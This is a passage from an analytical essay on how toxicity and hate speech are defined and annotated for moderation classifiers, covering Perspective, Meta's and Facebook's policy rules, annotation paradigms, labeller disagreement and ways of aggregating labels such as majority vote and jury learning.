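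Some evidence also counts against the assumption that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's social media feeds. The users then spent less time on the sites and looked at less content. In observational research, Rathje and colleagues found that hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter, and Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to have larger and deeper reply trees.

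Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the same content can repel some readers and engage others, so the definition treats a reaction that varies between readers as a property of the text. That seems right, though the studies do not show that nobody leaves. A thread can gain 50 replies from people who enjoy a fight while ten quieter readers give up on it, and a site that judges threads by their replies will count this one as a success. Jigsaw's developers had met women targeted by Gamergate and had good reason to care about readers like those ten. But in that case the definition should specify whose departure matters, and Jigsaw cannot determine from an average over all users whether to give the ten more weight than the 50.

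### Which groups, and which wrongs

Toxicity and hate speech are different categories. An insult about a commenter's spelling may be toxic, but it doesn't attack anyone's race or religion. Hartmann and colleagues document that researchers often use a toxicity score to study hate speech, sometimes without mentioning the difference. The term "hate speech" also has many definitions.

The legal scholar Robert Post, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes definitions of hate speech based on harm, the ideas expressed, the kinds of words used, and dignity. He does not think any of them captures the essence of hate speech. In his view, people should choose the definition that achieves their aims, after checking whether its harms outweigh its advantages, which makes the choice a value judgment.

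Definitions by form are the easiest to automate, because software can search for slurs. But they miss "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and they catch slurs that artists quote or that members of a group use among themselves. Definitions by content can cover hate speech that contains no slurs. Bhikhu Parekh's definition covers speech that expresses, encourages or stirs up hatred against a group identified by a feature such as race or religion. But "expresses hatred" could refer to what the speaker feels or to what the audience is likely to feel. Definitions by intent are particularly hard for a classifier to apply. Fortuna and colleagues relay the criticism that some researchers define abuse by the speaker's intention to harm, which is not always clear from the text alone.

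Other definitions depend on the effects of speech. Susan Brison defines hate speech as speech that vilifies people on the basis of characteristics such as race or sex, and does so face to face, by creating a hostile or intimidating environment, or as a kind of group libel. The Encyclopedia applies this definition to "Only French nationals should occupy France", which has roughly the same content as "Arabs out of France" in milder language. Whether it counts as hate speech depends on how likely it is to intimidate, which readers will disagree about. Jeremy Waldron focuses instead on a person's standing as a social equal. His approach explains why a flyer reading "Muslims Out!" can do harm without threatening any particular person, but it may also cover much contentious political speech.

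*"Hate Speech" and the New Tyranny over the Mind*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, objects that advocates of restriction define harm in broad and malleable ways and protect only selected groups. This objection has some force against a definition that refers only to "harm", because a moderator could stretch the word to cover any speech he disliked, but less against Brison's definition, which names particular wrongs. Narrowing the definition to slurs would give moderators less discretion, but it would also leave up statements such as "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur.

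Whoever defines hate speech also has to choose which groups the definition covers. *The "Who?" Question in the Hate Speech Debate* (Brown, 2017) examines which moral and practical considerations should decide which characteristics the law protects. The datasets that researchers use to train classifiers already reflect such choices. Waseem and Hovy's dataset, one of six that Fortuna and colleagues compared, defines hate speech largely as attacks on a minority, while Davidson and colleagues' dataset covers hatred or intended insults towards any "targeted group".

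Suppose a reader writes, "Everyone who votes for the Harvest Party is a moron," about an invented party that won the last election:

| Definition | Does the comment count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' hate speech | Yes | The writer means to insult the members of a group |
| Waseem and Hovy's hate speech | No | The winning party's voters are not a minority, and the comment contains no racial or sexist slur |
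| Jigsaw's toxicity, in its public wording | Only if it is likely to make people leave | It is rude, but the second condition depends on the readers |

All three verdicts are about the same words with the same meaning. A fourth dataset, HatEval, lists race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion, and adds "or other characteristics". Two careful labellers could read that phrase differently and reach opposite verdicts.

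There are good reasons to leave a party's voters off a list of protected groups. People can change their vote much more easily than their ethnicity, and citizens in a democracy need to be able to attack one another's political choices. But people can also change their religion, which nearly every list protects, and governments have persecuted people for belonging to the wrong party. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* raises a related question that a labeller cannot answer by reading a comment more closely: if defaming the followers of a religion is hate speech, is defaming the religion also hate speech?

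Fortuna and colleagues also tested how far the six datasets agree in practice. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its words, averaged the lists within each category, and measured the distances between the averages. Davidson's "hate speech" category was fairly close to HatEval's, but farther from Waseem and Hovy's. "Toxicity" in the Wikipedia set and "aggression" in a set of Facebook posts were not close at all, although both are umbrella terms for bad behaviour online. Perspective's success at detecting "hate speech" also varied a lot between datasets. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that researchers use many different definitions for equivalent concepts, which makes most of the public datasets incompatible.

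Definitions probably explain only part of these differences, because the datasets also came from different websites and their makers used different search terms. A model trained on tweets may do badly on Wikipedia arguments even if both datasets use the same definition. Still, combining the datasets under the label "hate speech" would teach a classifier that the Harvest Party comment both is and is not hate speech.

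Fortuna and colleagues recommend clear and distinctive definitions, and cite Waseem and Hovy's list of eleven criteria as a model. Such a list helps labellers agree, but applying it still requires value judgments. One criterion covers criticism of a minority "without a well founded argument", and another covers support for "problematic" hashtags, so labellers have to assess the quality of an argument and decide which causes are objectionable. Writing the criteria down lets critics point to the ones they reject.

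### Meta rewrites its definition

A company can also change how it defines a category. On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, replaced its rules on "hate speech" with rules on "hateful conduct". Schneider compared the old and new wording line by line in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Meta had deleted a statement that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion, along with every mention of the offline violence it might lead to.

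The new rules let users argue for keeping women or men out of military, police and teaching jobs and, on religious grounds, for keeping gay people out of them. Meta also dropped its bans on comparing groups to filth or disease and on describing women as household objects or property. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* still forbids insults about people's mental characteristics, including allegations of mental illness, but allows such allegations when they are based on gender or sexual orientation.

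The new rules loosened some restrictions but kept others, and some of their distinctions are very fine. According to internal materials that The Intercept (2025) obtained, Meta would allow "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up", on the ground that the second is an accusation that a group causes sickness. General comparisons to animals were still against the rules.

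A labeller who marked "Gay people are mentally ill" as a violation on 6 January applied Meta's policy correctly. Two days later the same label was wrong because Meta had changed the policy, although the sentence's meaning and its likely effect on a gay teenager who read it had not changed. A policy change like this also affects a classifier's measured performance. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, the software flagged 125, including 80 of the 100 that broke the rule. If a new version of the rule permits 30 of those 100, and the software had flagged 25 of the 30, its precision falls from 64 per cent to 44 per cent and its false positive rate rises from 5 per cent to 7.5 per cent, without any change to the software or the posts.

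When a label changes, the reasons people give for the change help show whether the category carries values. Astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and Pluto lost the label, but the change expressed no disapproval of Pluto. Meta's reasons were political and moral. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wanted to remove restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", as Fortune (2025) reported, and pointed to the recent elections. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that "mission creep" had made the rules too restrictive, in a post quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Kaplan thought it wrong that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms.

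The free-speech group FIRE, which discloses that Meta has donated to it, welcomed the changes as close to its own recommendations. It stressed Meta's admission that 10 to 20 per cent of its removals were mistakes, and approved of a separate decision to require more confidence before demoting a post. The error rate is a reason to better enforce whatever rules Meta has, but not to permit allegations of mental illness, because removing those was not a mistake under the old rules.

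Fortune reported that advocates for vulnerable groups expected Meta's looser rules to cause harm offline. That objection is partly a prediction, which evidence could confirm or refute. The digital-rights group EFF had complained for years that Meta removed too much, and had hoped for fewer mistaken removals of LGBTQ+ speech and political dissent. It objected that Meta had instead loosened the rules selectively, mostly in favour of speech against LGBTQ+ people, and suspected the company of trying to please the incoming American administration.

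EFF's charge of selectivity is the hardest for Meta to answer, because one can test it against Kaplan's own standard. People also argue about religion on television and in Congress, yet Meta still forbids users to call Muslims mentally ill for being Muslim. Meta may have a good reason for treating the two groups differently, but prominence in political debate cannot be that reason, since it applies to both.

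## What annotation guidelines decide

People who accept the same definition can still label a comment differently. Suppose a reader writes under the library report, "'Go back where you came from,' a man told my neighbour outside the library today." The quoted words attack someone for her origins, but whether the comment is hate speech depends on whether labellers should judge the words themselves or the writer's purpose in repeating them. If the annotation guidelines don't specify which, each labeller has to decide. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), most researchers define their categories without explaining how to interpret the definitions.

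### Questions, context and doubt

Depending on the guideline, labellers report their own reaction, guess other people's, or apply written criteria. A former councillor who is used to abuse might not find "moron" toxic herself, but she might expect it to drive newcomers away and judge that it meets a criterion covering all personal insults.

Small changes to the question can also change the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments, each of which forbade three features. They showed some participants the code and asked whether an item broke it. They asked others whether each feature was present, without showing them the code, and counted a violation if a participant said yes to any of the three. For each code, 20 people in each condition judged each of 2,000 items. The factual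 questions produced more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments, which suggests that applying a rule involves more than spotting its features.

Only 3.5 per cent of the comments got significantly different verdicts, but this is still evidence against the idea that labellers can describe comments neutrally and leave the value judgment to an editor. An editor who turns their descriptions into verdicts will probably hold more comments than people who knew the rule would have. Balagopalan and colleagues found that models they trained on the factual answers also predicted violations too often, and they name Perspective as a system built on such labels.

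Labellers' answers also depend on what they can see. "You people never learn" may be aimed at the council or at an ethnic group, depending on the comment above it. Jigsaw's crowdworkers saw no surrounding conversation. Davidson and colleagues told their labellers to think about the context in which a tweet might appear, which risks making the task more subjective because each labeller has to imagine that context. If labellers know who wrote a comment, or even just which dialect the writer probably uses, they can also treat the same words differently for different people, which some people would call accuracy and others favouritism.

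The guideline also has to cover quotation, irony and counter-speech, which opposes hateful speech and often repeats it. Meta allows users to repeat a slur or somebody else's attack in order to condemn or report it, and allows satire only when it mocks the offending content or whoever it attributes that content to. If the writer's intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. These exceptions can be hard to apply. In 2017 the musician Janis Ian posted a photo of a man with a swastika tattoo, with text urging people to speak out against a Nazi rally. ProPublica reported that Facebook removed the post and banned her from posting for several days, then apologised after her fans protested. Software makes similar mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gligorić and colleagues in which Perspective labelled counter-speech as hateful.

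### Asking for opinions or asking for a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing labellers. In *descriptive annotation*, labellers are invited to give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. A sociologist studying what different groups find hateful needs this kind. In *prescriptive annotation*, labellers are asked to apply the one view stated in the guideline instead of their own, which is what a company needs when it trains software to enforce its policy.

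A descriptive dataset may need dozens or hundreds of labellers per text to represent a population, and its makers can't easily distinguish an unusual opinion from a careless mistake. Prescriptive annotation requires somebody to choose the view that every labeller will apply, and that person may not consult the people the rule affects most. Röttger and colleagues think that most datasets fall between the two approaches and serve neither purpose. Jigsaw's labelling seems to be an example, since it gave crowdworkers a short definition that left a lot to their judgment but first tested them against "correct" answers.

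To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 labellers into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
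| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. For example, if two people label posts at random and each choose "not hateful" 80 per cent of the time, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of posts. The descriptive group's figures imply a chance level of about 67 per cent, so its 73.9 per cent agreement was only slightly better than chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

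Labellers in the control group, who were given a formal question and a short definition, agreed with each other no more than labellers who were asked for their personal feelings. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. It was the detailed guidelines that raised agreement. The experiment used only one set of guidelines and 200 posts, so it does not show which instructions mattered or how well other guidelines would work.

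High agreement shows that labellers understood an instruction and followed it, but not that the instruction was right. Labellers could agree perfectly when applying either Meta's old rule on allegations of mental illness or its new one, so their agreement is no reason to prefer one rule over the other. Labellers instructed to mark every comment containing the word "immigrant" as hateful would probably also have an agreement score close to 1.

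Agreement is still worth measuring because, under a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means that somebody misapplied the instructions or that the instructions were inadequate. A newspaper whose labellers often disagree can hardly claim to apply its rule evenly. But people have to examine the rule's reasons and consequences to find out whether it is a good one.

### "White men" and "black children"

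In June 2017 Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) defined hate speech as anything that directly attacks people based on their "protected characteristics". This leaves open what a moderator should do when an attack mentions two traits and only one is protected. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), published by the news organisation ProPublica, described training documents that contained the answer. One slide had a question about which of three groups Facebook protected (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

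The protected traits were race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. A group defined by several traits counted as protected only if all of them were on the list. Gizmodo summarised the rule as "protected + not protected = not protected". The answer on the slide follows directly:

| Group | First trait | Second trait | Result |
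|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: protected | Sex: protected | Protected |
| Black children | Race: protected | Age: not protected | Not protected |
| Female drivers | Sex: protected | Driving: not protected | Not protected |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion: protected | Radicalisation: not protected | Not protected |

The rule also explains two decisions that had looked inconsistent. Facebook left up a post in which Clay Higgins, a US congressman, called for killing "radicalized" Muslims, because he had named only a subset of Muslims. It removed a post by the poet Didi Delgado that began "All white people are racist", because whites as a whole are a protected group.

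Facebook left subsets such as female drivers unprotected because they had not seemed especially sensitive and the default was to allow speech, according to a person familiar with the decision. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, said that the company wanted standards it could apply consistently around the world, and accepted that they would not always lead to perfect outcomes. If one protected trait were enough to protect a group, "Italian politicians are crooks" would be hate speech, and so would much other ordinary political complaint. Asking whether the writer attacked the group because of the protected trait would have required moderators to judge motives within seconds.

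These reasons support having some rule about subsets, but they don't support Facebook's. Under that rule, a writer could turn a forbidden attack on black people into a permitted one by adding the word "children", even though every black child is a black person. Moderators could apply the rule consistently and still leave black children unprotected from these attacks.

The law professor Danielle Citron raised a different objection, that colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it" and take protection away from those who really need it. Her criticism concerns the protection of white men, which follows from treating all races and both sexes alike. Facebook could therefore extend protection to black children without addressing her objection.

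Facebook added age to its protected traits after the article, but ProPublica found that the rules still allowed attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers. A later version of the policy, preserved in Meta's change log, reversed the default by covering all subsets of protected groups except those described as having committed violent crimes or sexual offences. The current policy protects age when a post mentions it along with another protected trait, so it covers black children. It also gives some protection to traits such as occupation when a post mentions them along with a protected trait.

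The policy continued to treat groups symmetrically. It forbade both "boys are gross" and "the trans community is gross", although Facebook (2019) reported in slides for a policy forum that people in its own research considered the first less severe. Combinations of traits also still affect what the policy allows. In leaked examples from 2025 that The Intercept published, Meta forbade "Christian men are totally useless" but allowed "Mexican immigrants are trash!", probably because it protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks.

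### A codebook built from Twitter's policy

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined how well Twitter had enforced its ban on hateful conduct in 2022. The researchers used prescriptive annotation so that the labels would reflect Twitter's policy and not the labellers' opinions. Their 36 labellers, three for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, marked 540,000 tweets.

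The codebook turned the policy into a short series of decisions. A tweet was *hate* if it promoted violence against, or directly attacked, a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. A tweet with abuse, profanity or insults aimed at anyone else was *offensive*, which the policy allowed. Everything else was *neutral*. Labellers then separated violent hate, such as a call to exterminate a group, from other hate, such as a call to ban a group from public life. Under these rules, "Whoever voted for this is a moron" is offensive and may stay up, although it would be toxic under Jigsaw's labelling scheme.

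Labellers saw only the text of each tweet. In each batch of 2,500 tweets, the researchers hid four known examples, two of them from hate speech datasets, and sent back the whole batch if a labeller missed any. The majority answer of three labellers became the label, but the first author reviewed every tweet that any of them had called hateful and corrected the label if necessary. One person's reading of the policy therefore settled the disputed cases, which makes the labels more consistent. However, a hateful tweet that all three labellers overlooked would not have reached the first author.

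Kappa for the three categories was 0.50 overall, ranging from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.78 in Röttger and colleagues' earlier experiment, but the two figures are hard to compare because the labellers in that experiment had only two categories and worked on posts from an existing hate speech dataset. Even so, a kappa of 0.50 suggests that trained people with a detailed codebook still have to use a lot of judgment on ordinary tweets.

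### From the labeller's discretion to the author's

Supporters of detailed guidelines could reply that the remaining disagreement is a reason to write better rules. If a guideline covered every case, labellers would have no discretion, so their values could not influence the labels. Facebook's history gives this some support. In 2008 its rulebook was one page that ended, "Take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable." By 2013 it ran to 15,000 words. According to the 2017 documents, users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". A moderator can apply that rule by distinguishing an adjective from a noun, without needing an opinion about migration.

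Detailed rules reduce the influence of the labeller's values. But somebody at Facebook still had to decide that the noun was worse than the adjective and that migrants should get less protection than religious groups. Whoever writes the guideline makes these choices once, and they affect every label.

A guideline writer who wants labellers to agree may also favour rules about wording, because they are easier to apply consistently than rules about meaning. A Facebook spokesperson told ProPublica that the company's guidelines were sometimes blunter than it would like because it wanted to apply them consistently across regions and cultures. Facebook left up a photo that mocked a black man with racist stereotypes about food and speech, on the grounds that it contained no specific attack on a protected group. A more consistent guideline can therefore be more lenient towards people who express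 contempt indirectly.

Facebook's reviewers made mistakes even with guidelines that ran to thousands of words. ProPublica asked the company about 49 decisions that ProPublica's readers had disputed, and Facebook admitted that its reviewers had got 22 of them wrong. This is not an overall error rate, because the sample included only disputed decisions.

The strongest argument for detailed guidelines is that outsiders can examine them. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written guideline lets people review and challenge the view that labellers apply. Citron could criticise Facebook's rule because it was written down, whereas nobody could have examined what made thousands of moderators uncomfortable. But in 2017 she needed a leak to see the rule, because Facebook did not publish its detailed rules. Publishing a policy may not be enough either. An earlier version of Meta's public policy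 forbade certain "unqualified behavioral statements" about protected groups, but Meta defined "unqualified" in its internal guidelines, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

A checklist by Wang, Venkit and colleagues (2025) covers what definitions and context labellers received, and whether their instructions match the platform's policy. Even good answers would not show which instruction produced a particular label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that labellers rarely record this, and proposes that datasets report the guidelines behind each label. If Facebook had kept such records in 2017, it could have counted how many attacks its moderators left up only because the target was a subset of a protected group.

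## Labeller disagreement and the rule that settles it

Two labellers who read the same instruction may give a comment different labels because one of them misread the comment, because the instruction allows both labels, or because they disagree about what people should be free to say. Even a complete record of the instructions would not show which of these happened, and nobody can tell once the dataset's makers have reduced the answers to a single label.

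### Mistakes, unclear rules and differing values

A majority vote treats these three causes of disagreement alike. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates them because they call for different remedies. A company can train careless labellers better and rewrite an unclear rule, but if labellers hold different values, someone has to decide whose values the software will follow.

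Asking labellers for their reasons is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. The researchers therefore inferred each labeller's rules from the labels alone. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations between a user and a chatbot. A language model first recorded which features each conversation contained, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. For each labeller, the researchers then fitted a short set of rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is". They fitted another set to safety experts' labels and looked for rules that a labeller seemed to follow but the experts did not.

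Some labellers marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. Oesterling and colleagues count this as a mistake, because labellers were supposed to judge only the reply. Other labellers objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them, so the researchers attribute these disagreements to the policy.

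To find where values differed, researchers compared the rules that fitted each demographic group's majority answers. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot later replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it.

The method works in a simple test. The researchers told one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. But the researchers acknowledge that the fitted rules show only what people disagree about, not why, so they still have to decide which cause is responsible. Older labellers may care less about correcting falsehoods, or they may just think that hardly anyone takes a flat Earth seriously. The researchers also note that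 unclear rules and differing values are hard to separate. Clarifying whether a chatbot may change the subject, for example, requires a value judgment about how firmly it should contradict people.

### Who disagrees

Labellers' beliefs can predict their answers much better than their race or gender can. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 posts and measured their attitudes with questionnaires. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six labellers for each post. Participants in both studies were asked for their own reactions and were not given a definition to apply.

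The 15 posts included hostile remarks about Black people and posts that were objectionable only for their swearing. The table shows how labellers' attitudes correlated with how offensive they found each kind. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Labeller's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | Not significant |
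| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | Not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservatives objected less than liberals to the anti-Black posts, which included "Where is white history month?", and more to the swearing, which included a complaint about mosquito bites, so they were not simply more lenient. Black labellers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white labellers rated them 3.59, a fairly small difference. A third set of posts was in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect that many African Americans and some others use. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white labellers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. In the second study, conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

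The largest correlation may arise because the two answers express the same opinion, in which case neither explains the other. The questionnaire on racist beliefs partly measures whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and a person who denies it is unlikely to see anything racist in asking for a white history month.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used a much larger dataset, in which 16,221 Americans said whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan should be removed. About five people judged each of the 102,463 comments, and they all agreed on more than half of them. On the rest, Chen and Lee estimate that women chose removal 33 per cent of the time and men 30 per cent, after adjusting for other characteristics such as age, education and politics. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents chose it 33 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for everyone else.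 Black, Asian and Hispanic respondents all wanted more removal than white respondents. The article's text gives Asian respondents the highest rate, at 39 per cent, and Black respondents 35 per cent, but its regression table reverses the order of these two groups.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators to measure the effect of such gaps. For each comment, the actual answer of one randomly chosen team member decided whether it stayed up. The researchers calculated how far the average toxicity of the remaining comments fell, according to each group's own ratings. As the share of men on the team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the reduction for women shrank from 22.5 to 12 per cent. With teams that matched the general population or one of three other real populations, the reduction was 9 to 11 per cent for LGB respondents and 14 to 18 per cent for others. When a majority of five moderators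 decided, LGB respondents remained worse off than others until they made up about 70 per cent of the pool.

Part of this effect may come from the method. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who removed it was often one of very few members of their group who had rated it, and their rating made up much of the group's toxicity score. The pattern persisted when Chen and Lee estimated how people would have judged comments they never saw, but Chen and Lee had adjusted those estimates to fit each group's ratings. The respondents were also giving their own opinions, not applying a platform's rules, so the simulation is weak evidence about moderators who work from a detailed guideline.

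### Agreement that people do not notice

Other research suggests that people agree more than they think. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,357 Americans in December 2023. They described hostile posts to each participant, randomly varying who the posts attacked (Black, white, Jewish or Palestinian people), how severe they were, and who wrote them. Participants said whether they would remove the posts, then guessed what a typical Republican and a typical Democrat would do.

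Democrats and Republicans both gave higher priority to removing posts against Black and Jewish people than posts against white people, and both removed severe posts more often than mild ones. The post author's party made no difference to either side. The main difference in their priorities was that only Democrats put posts against Palestinians ahead of posts against white people. Democrats were also usually 10 to 20 percentage points more willing to remove posts. They underestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-Black posts, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove anti-white ones.

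These results are compatible with those of Sap and colleagues because the two studies set different tasks. Solomon and colleagues told participants which group a post attacked and how severely, whereas a labeller has to work that out from the text. People can agree that dehumanising attacks on Black people should be removed but disagree about whether a remark about white history month is an attack.

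The political pattern also depends on the material. In Chen and Lee's data, liberals chose removal less often than conservatives, the reverse of what Solomon and colleagues found. This may be because ordinary online comments contain a lot of swearing, which bothers conservatives more. A newspaper that balanced its labellers by party might therefore get a stricter filter for some kinds of comment and a more lenient one for others.

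Research on misinformation provides the clearest evidence that values alone can divide people. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted a false headline removed 69 per cent of the time and Republicans 34 per cent. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. Even among participants who accepted that the headlines were inaccurate, Democrats were nearly twice as likely to favour removal. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, by Kozyreva and colleagues, also found partisan differences among people with accurate beliefs about the facts.

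Part of this gap reflects favouritism rather than principle. Democrats were less willing to remove false headlines that favoured their own side (64 per cent) than ones that favoured Republicans (75 per cent), while Republicans treated both kinds alike. But most of the gap remained whichever party a headline favoured, so better information about the headlines would not have closed it.

### How the choice of labellers can decide the label

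Suppose a reader writes under the library report, "It was a lovely quiet library until those families moved in." One immigrant community makes up 20 per cent of the newspaper's pool of labellers. Its members have heard the phrase "those families" before, and all of them call the comment hateful. Of the other labellers, 25 per cent do. The share of the whole pool that calls it hateful is:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

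The newspaper picks five labellers at random and goes with the majority. The chance that at least three of the five call the comment hateful is:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

So the comment has a 32 per cent chance of entering the training data as hateful; otherwise it enters as acceptable. Now suppose the newspaper chooses the five labellers so that each has an even chance of coming from the targeted community. Each labeller then has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 chance of answering "hateful", and the chance of a majority for "hateful" rises to about 72 per cent, even though nobody in the pool has changed their mind.

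Hiring more labellers gives a more reliable measure of what a pool thinks, but the newspaper still has to decide which pool to ask. With 25 labellers instead of five, the chance that a majority votes "hateful" falls to about 15 per cent under random selection and rises to about 90 per cent under the other method.

### Four ways to use the answers

The best argument for *majority vote* is that it corrects mistakes. If each labeller independently gets a comment right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five will be right about 94 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that there is a right answer and that labellers miss it at random. When labellers differ in their values, a majority vote adopts the values of the larger side. A labelling pool is made up of whoever accepted the work, so its majority lacks the authority of a majority of a town's citizens. *Dealing with Disagreements*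 (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, most of whom are younger.

Majority labels can also make a classifier look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that one toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when researchers accounted for the outvoted labellers.

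Developers can instead *keep the full distribution of answers* and train the software to predict, for example, that 40 per cent of labellers would call the library comment hateful. This preserves more information, but the newspaper still has to publish the comment or hold it. If it holds comments that at least half of labellers would call hateful, it is using majority vote again, and if it holds them at 30 per cent, a minority can block a comment. The distribution also records how many people objected but not who they were, so 40 per cent could mean that everyone in one community was alarmed or that tastes differed mildly across the whole town.

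A third method is to *model each labeller* separately, predicting how each person would answer. *Dealing with Disagreements* treats each labeller's answers as a separate prediction task. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) first predicts which group a text might target, then how members of that group would rate it. This did 22 per cent better at predicting the targeted group's combined ratings than a model that ignored individual labellers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups labellers by how far they agree with one another. With all these methods, someone still has to decide whose predicted answers count. If developers average the predictions for all labellers, they again give the larger group more influence.

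*Jury learning* makes that decision explicit. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five labellers who also reported characteristics such as their race, gender and politics. The person running the system chooses the makeup of a jury, usually of 12 people, such as six women and six men. The software picks labellers who fit that description, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the predictions. The labellers themselves never see the new comment or discuss it. The software repeats this with 100 different sets of matching labellers and reports the median result.

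The verdict on the library comment depends on how many of the 12 jurors belong to the targeted community. A jury with *k* members of that community would produce, on average, *k* + 0.25 × (12 − *k*) votes for "hateful". Two members, roughly the community's share of the pool, would give an average of 4.5 votes. Four would give six, a tie, and five would give 6.75, a majority. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, so an editor could see how close a case was.

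On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, their model's predictions for individual labellers were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black labellers, the new model reduced the average error from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. Some of those changes may have come from the new model rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both at once.

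Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their system to exclude a relevant group, or could fill a jury with racists and get a racist classifier. They also warn that a company might blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for. They therefore want organisations to publish the composition of their juries. An editor who gives five seats to one community can at least defend that number to readers, whereas most newspapers that buy a classifier trained on majority labels don't know which labellers were outvoted, or by whom.

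### Testing the repairs

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, June 2026) seems to show that these repairs do not work. It examines HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on nearly half of the posts. In the test portion, 42.6 per cent of these disagreements were between "hate speech" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". The researchers see this as a concentration of disagreement over how severe a post must be to count as hate speech. But in the other 57.4 per cent at least one labeller chose "normal", so more than half of the disagreements were about whether the post was objectionable at all.

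Muhumuza and colleagues trained the same kind of language model in three ways:

| Training method | Accuracy where labellers agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Full distribution of answers | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| A predictor for each labeller, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% |

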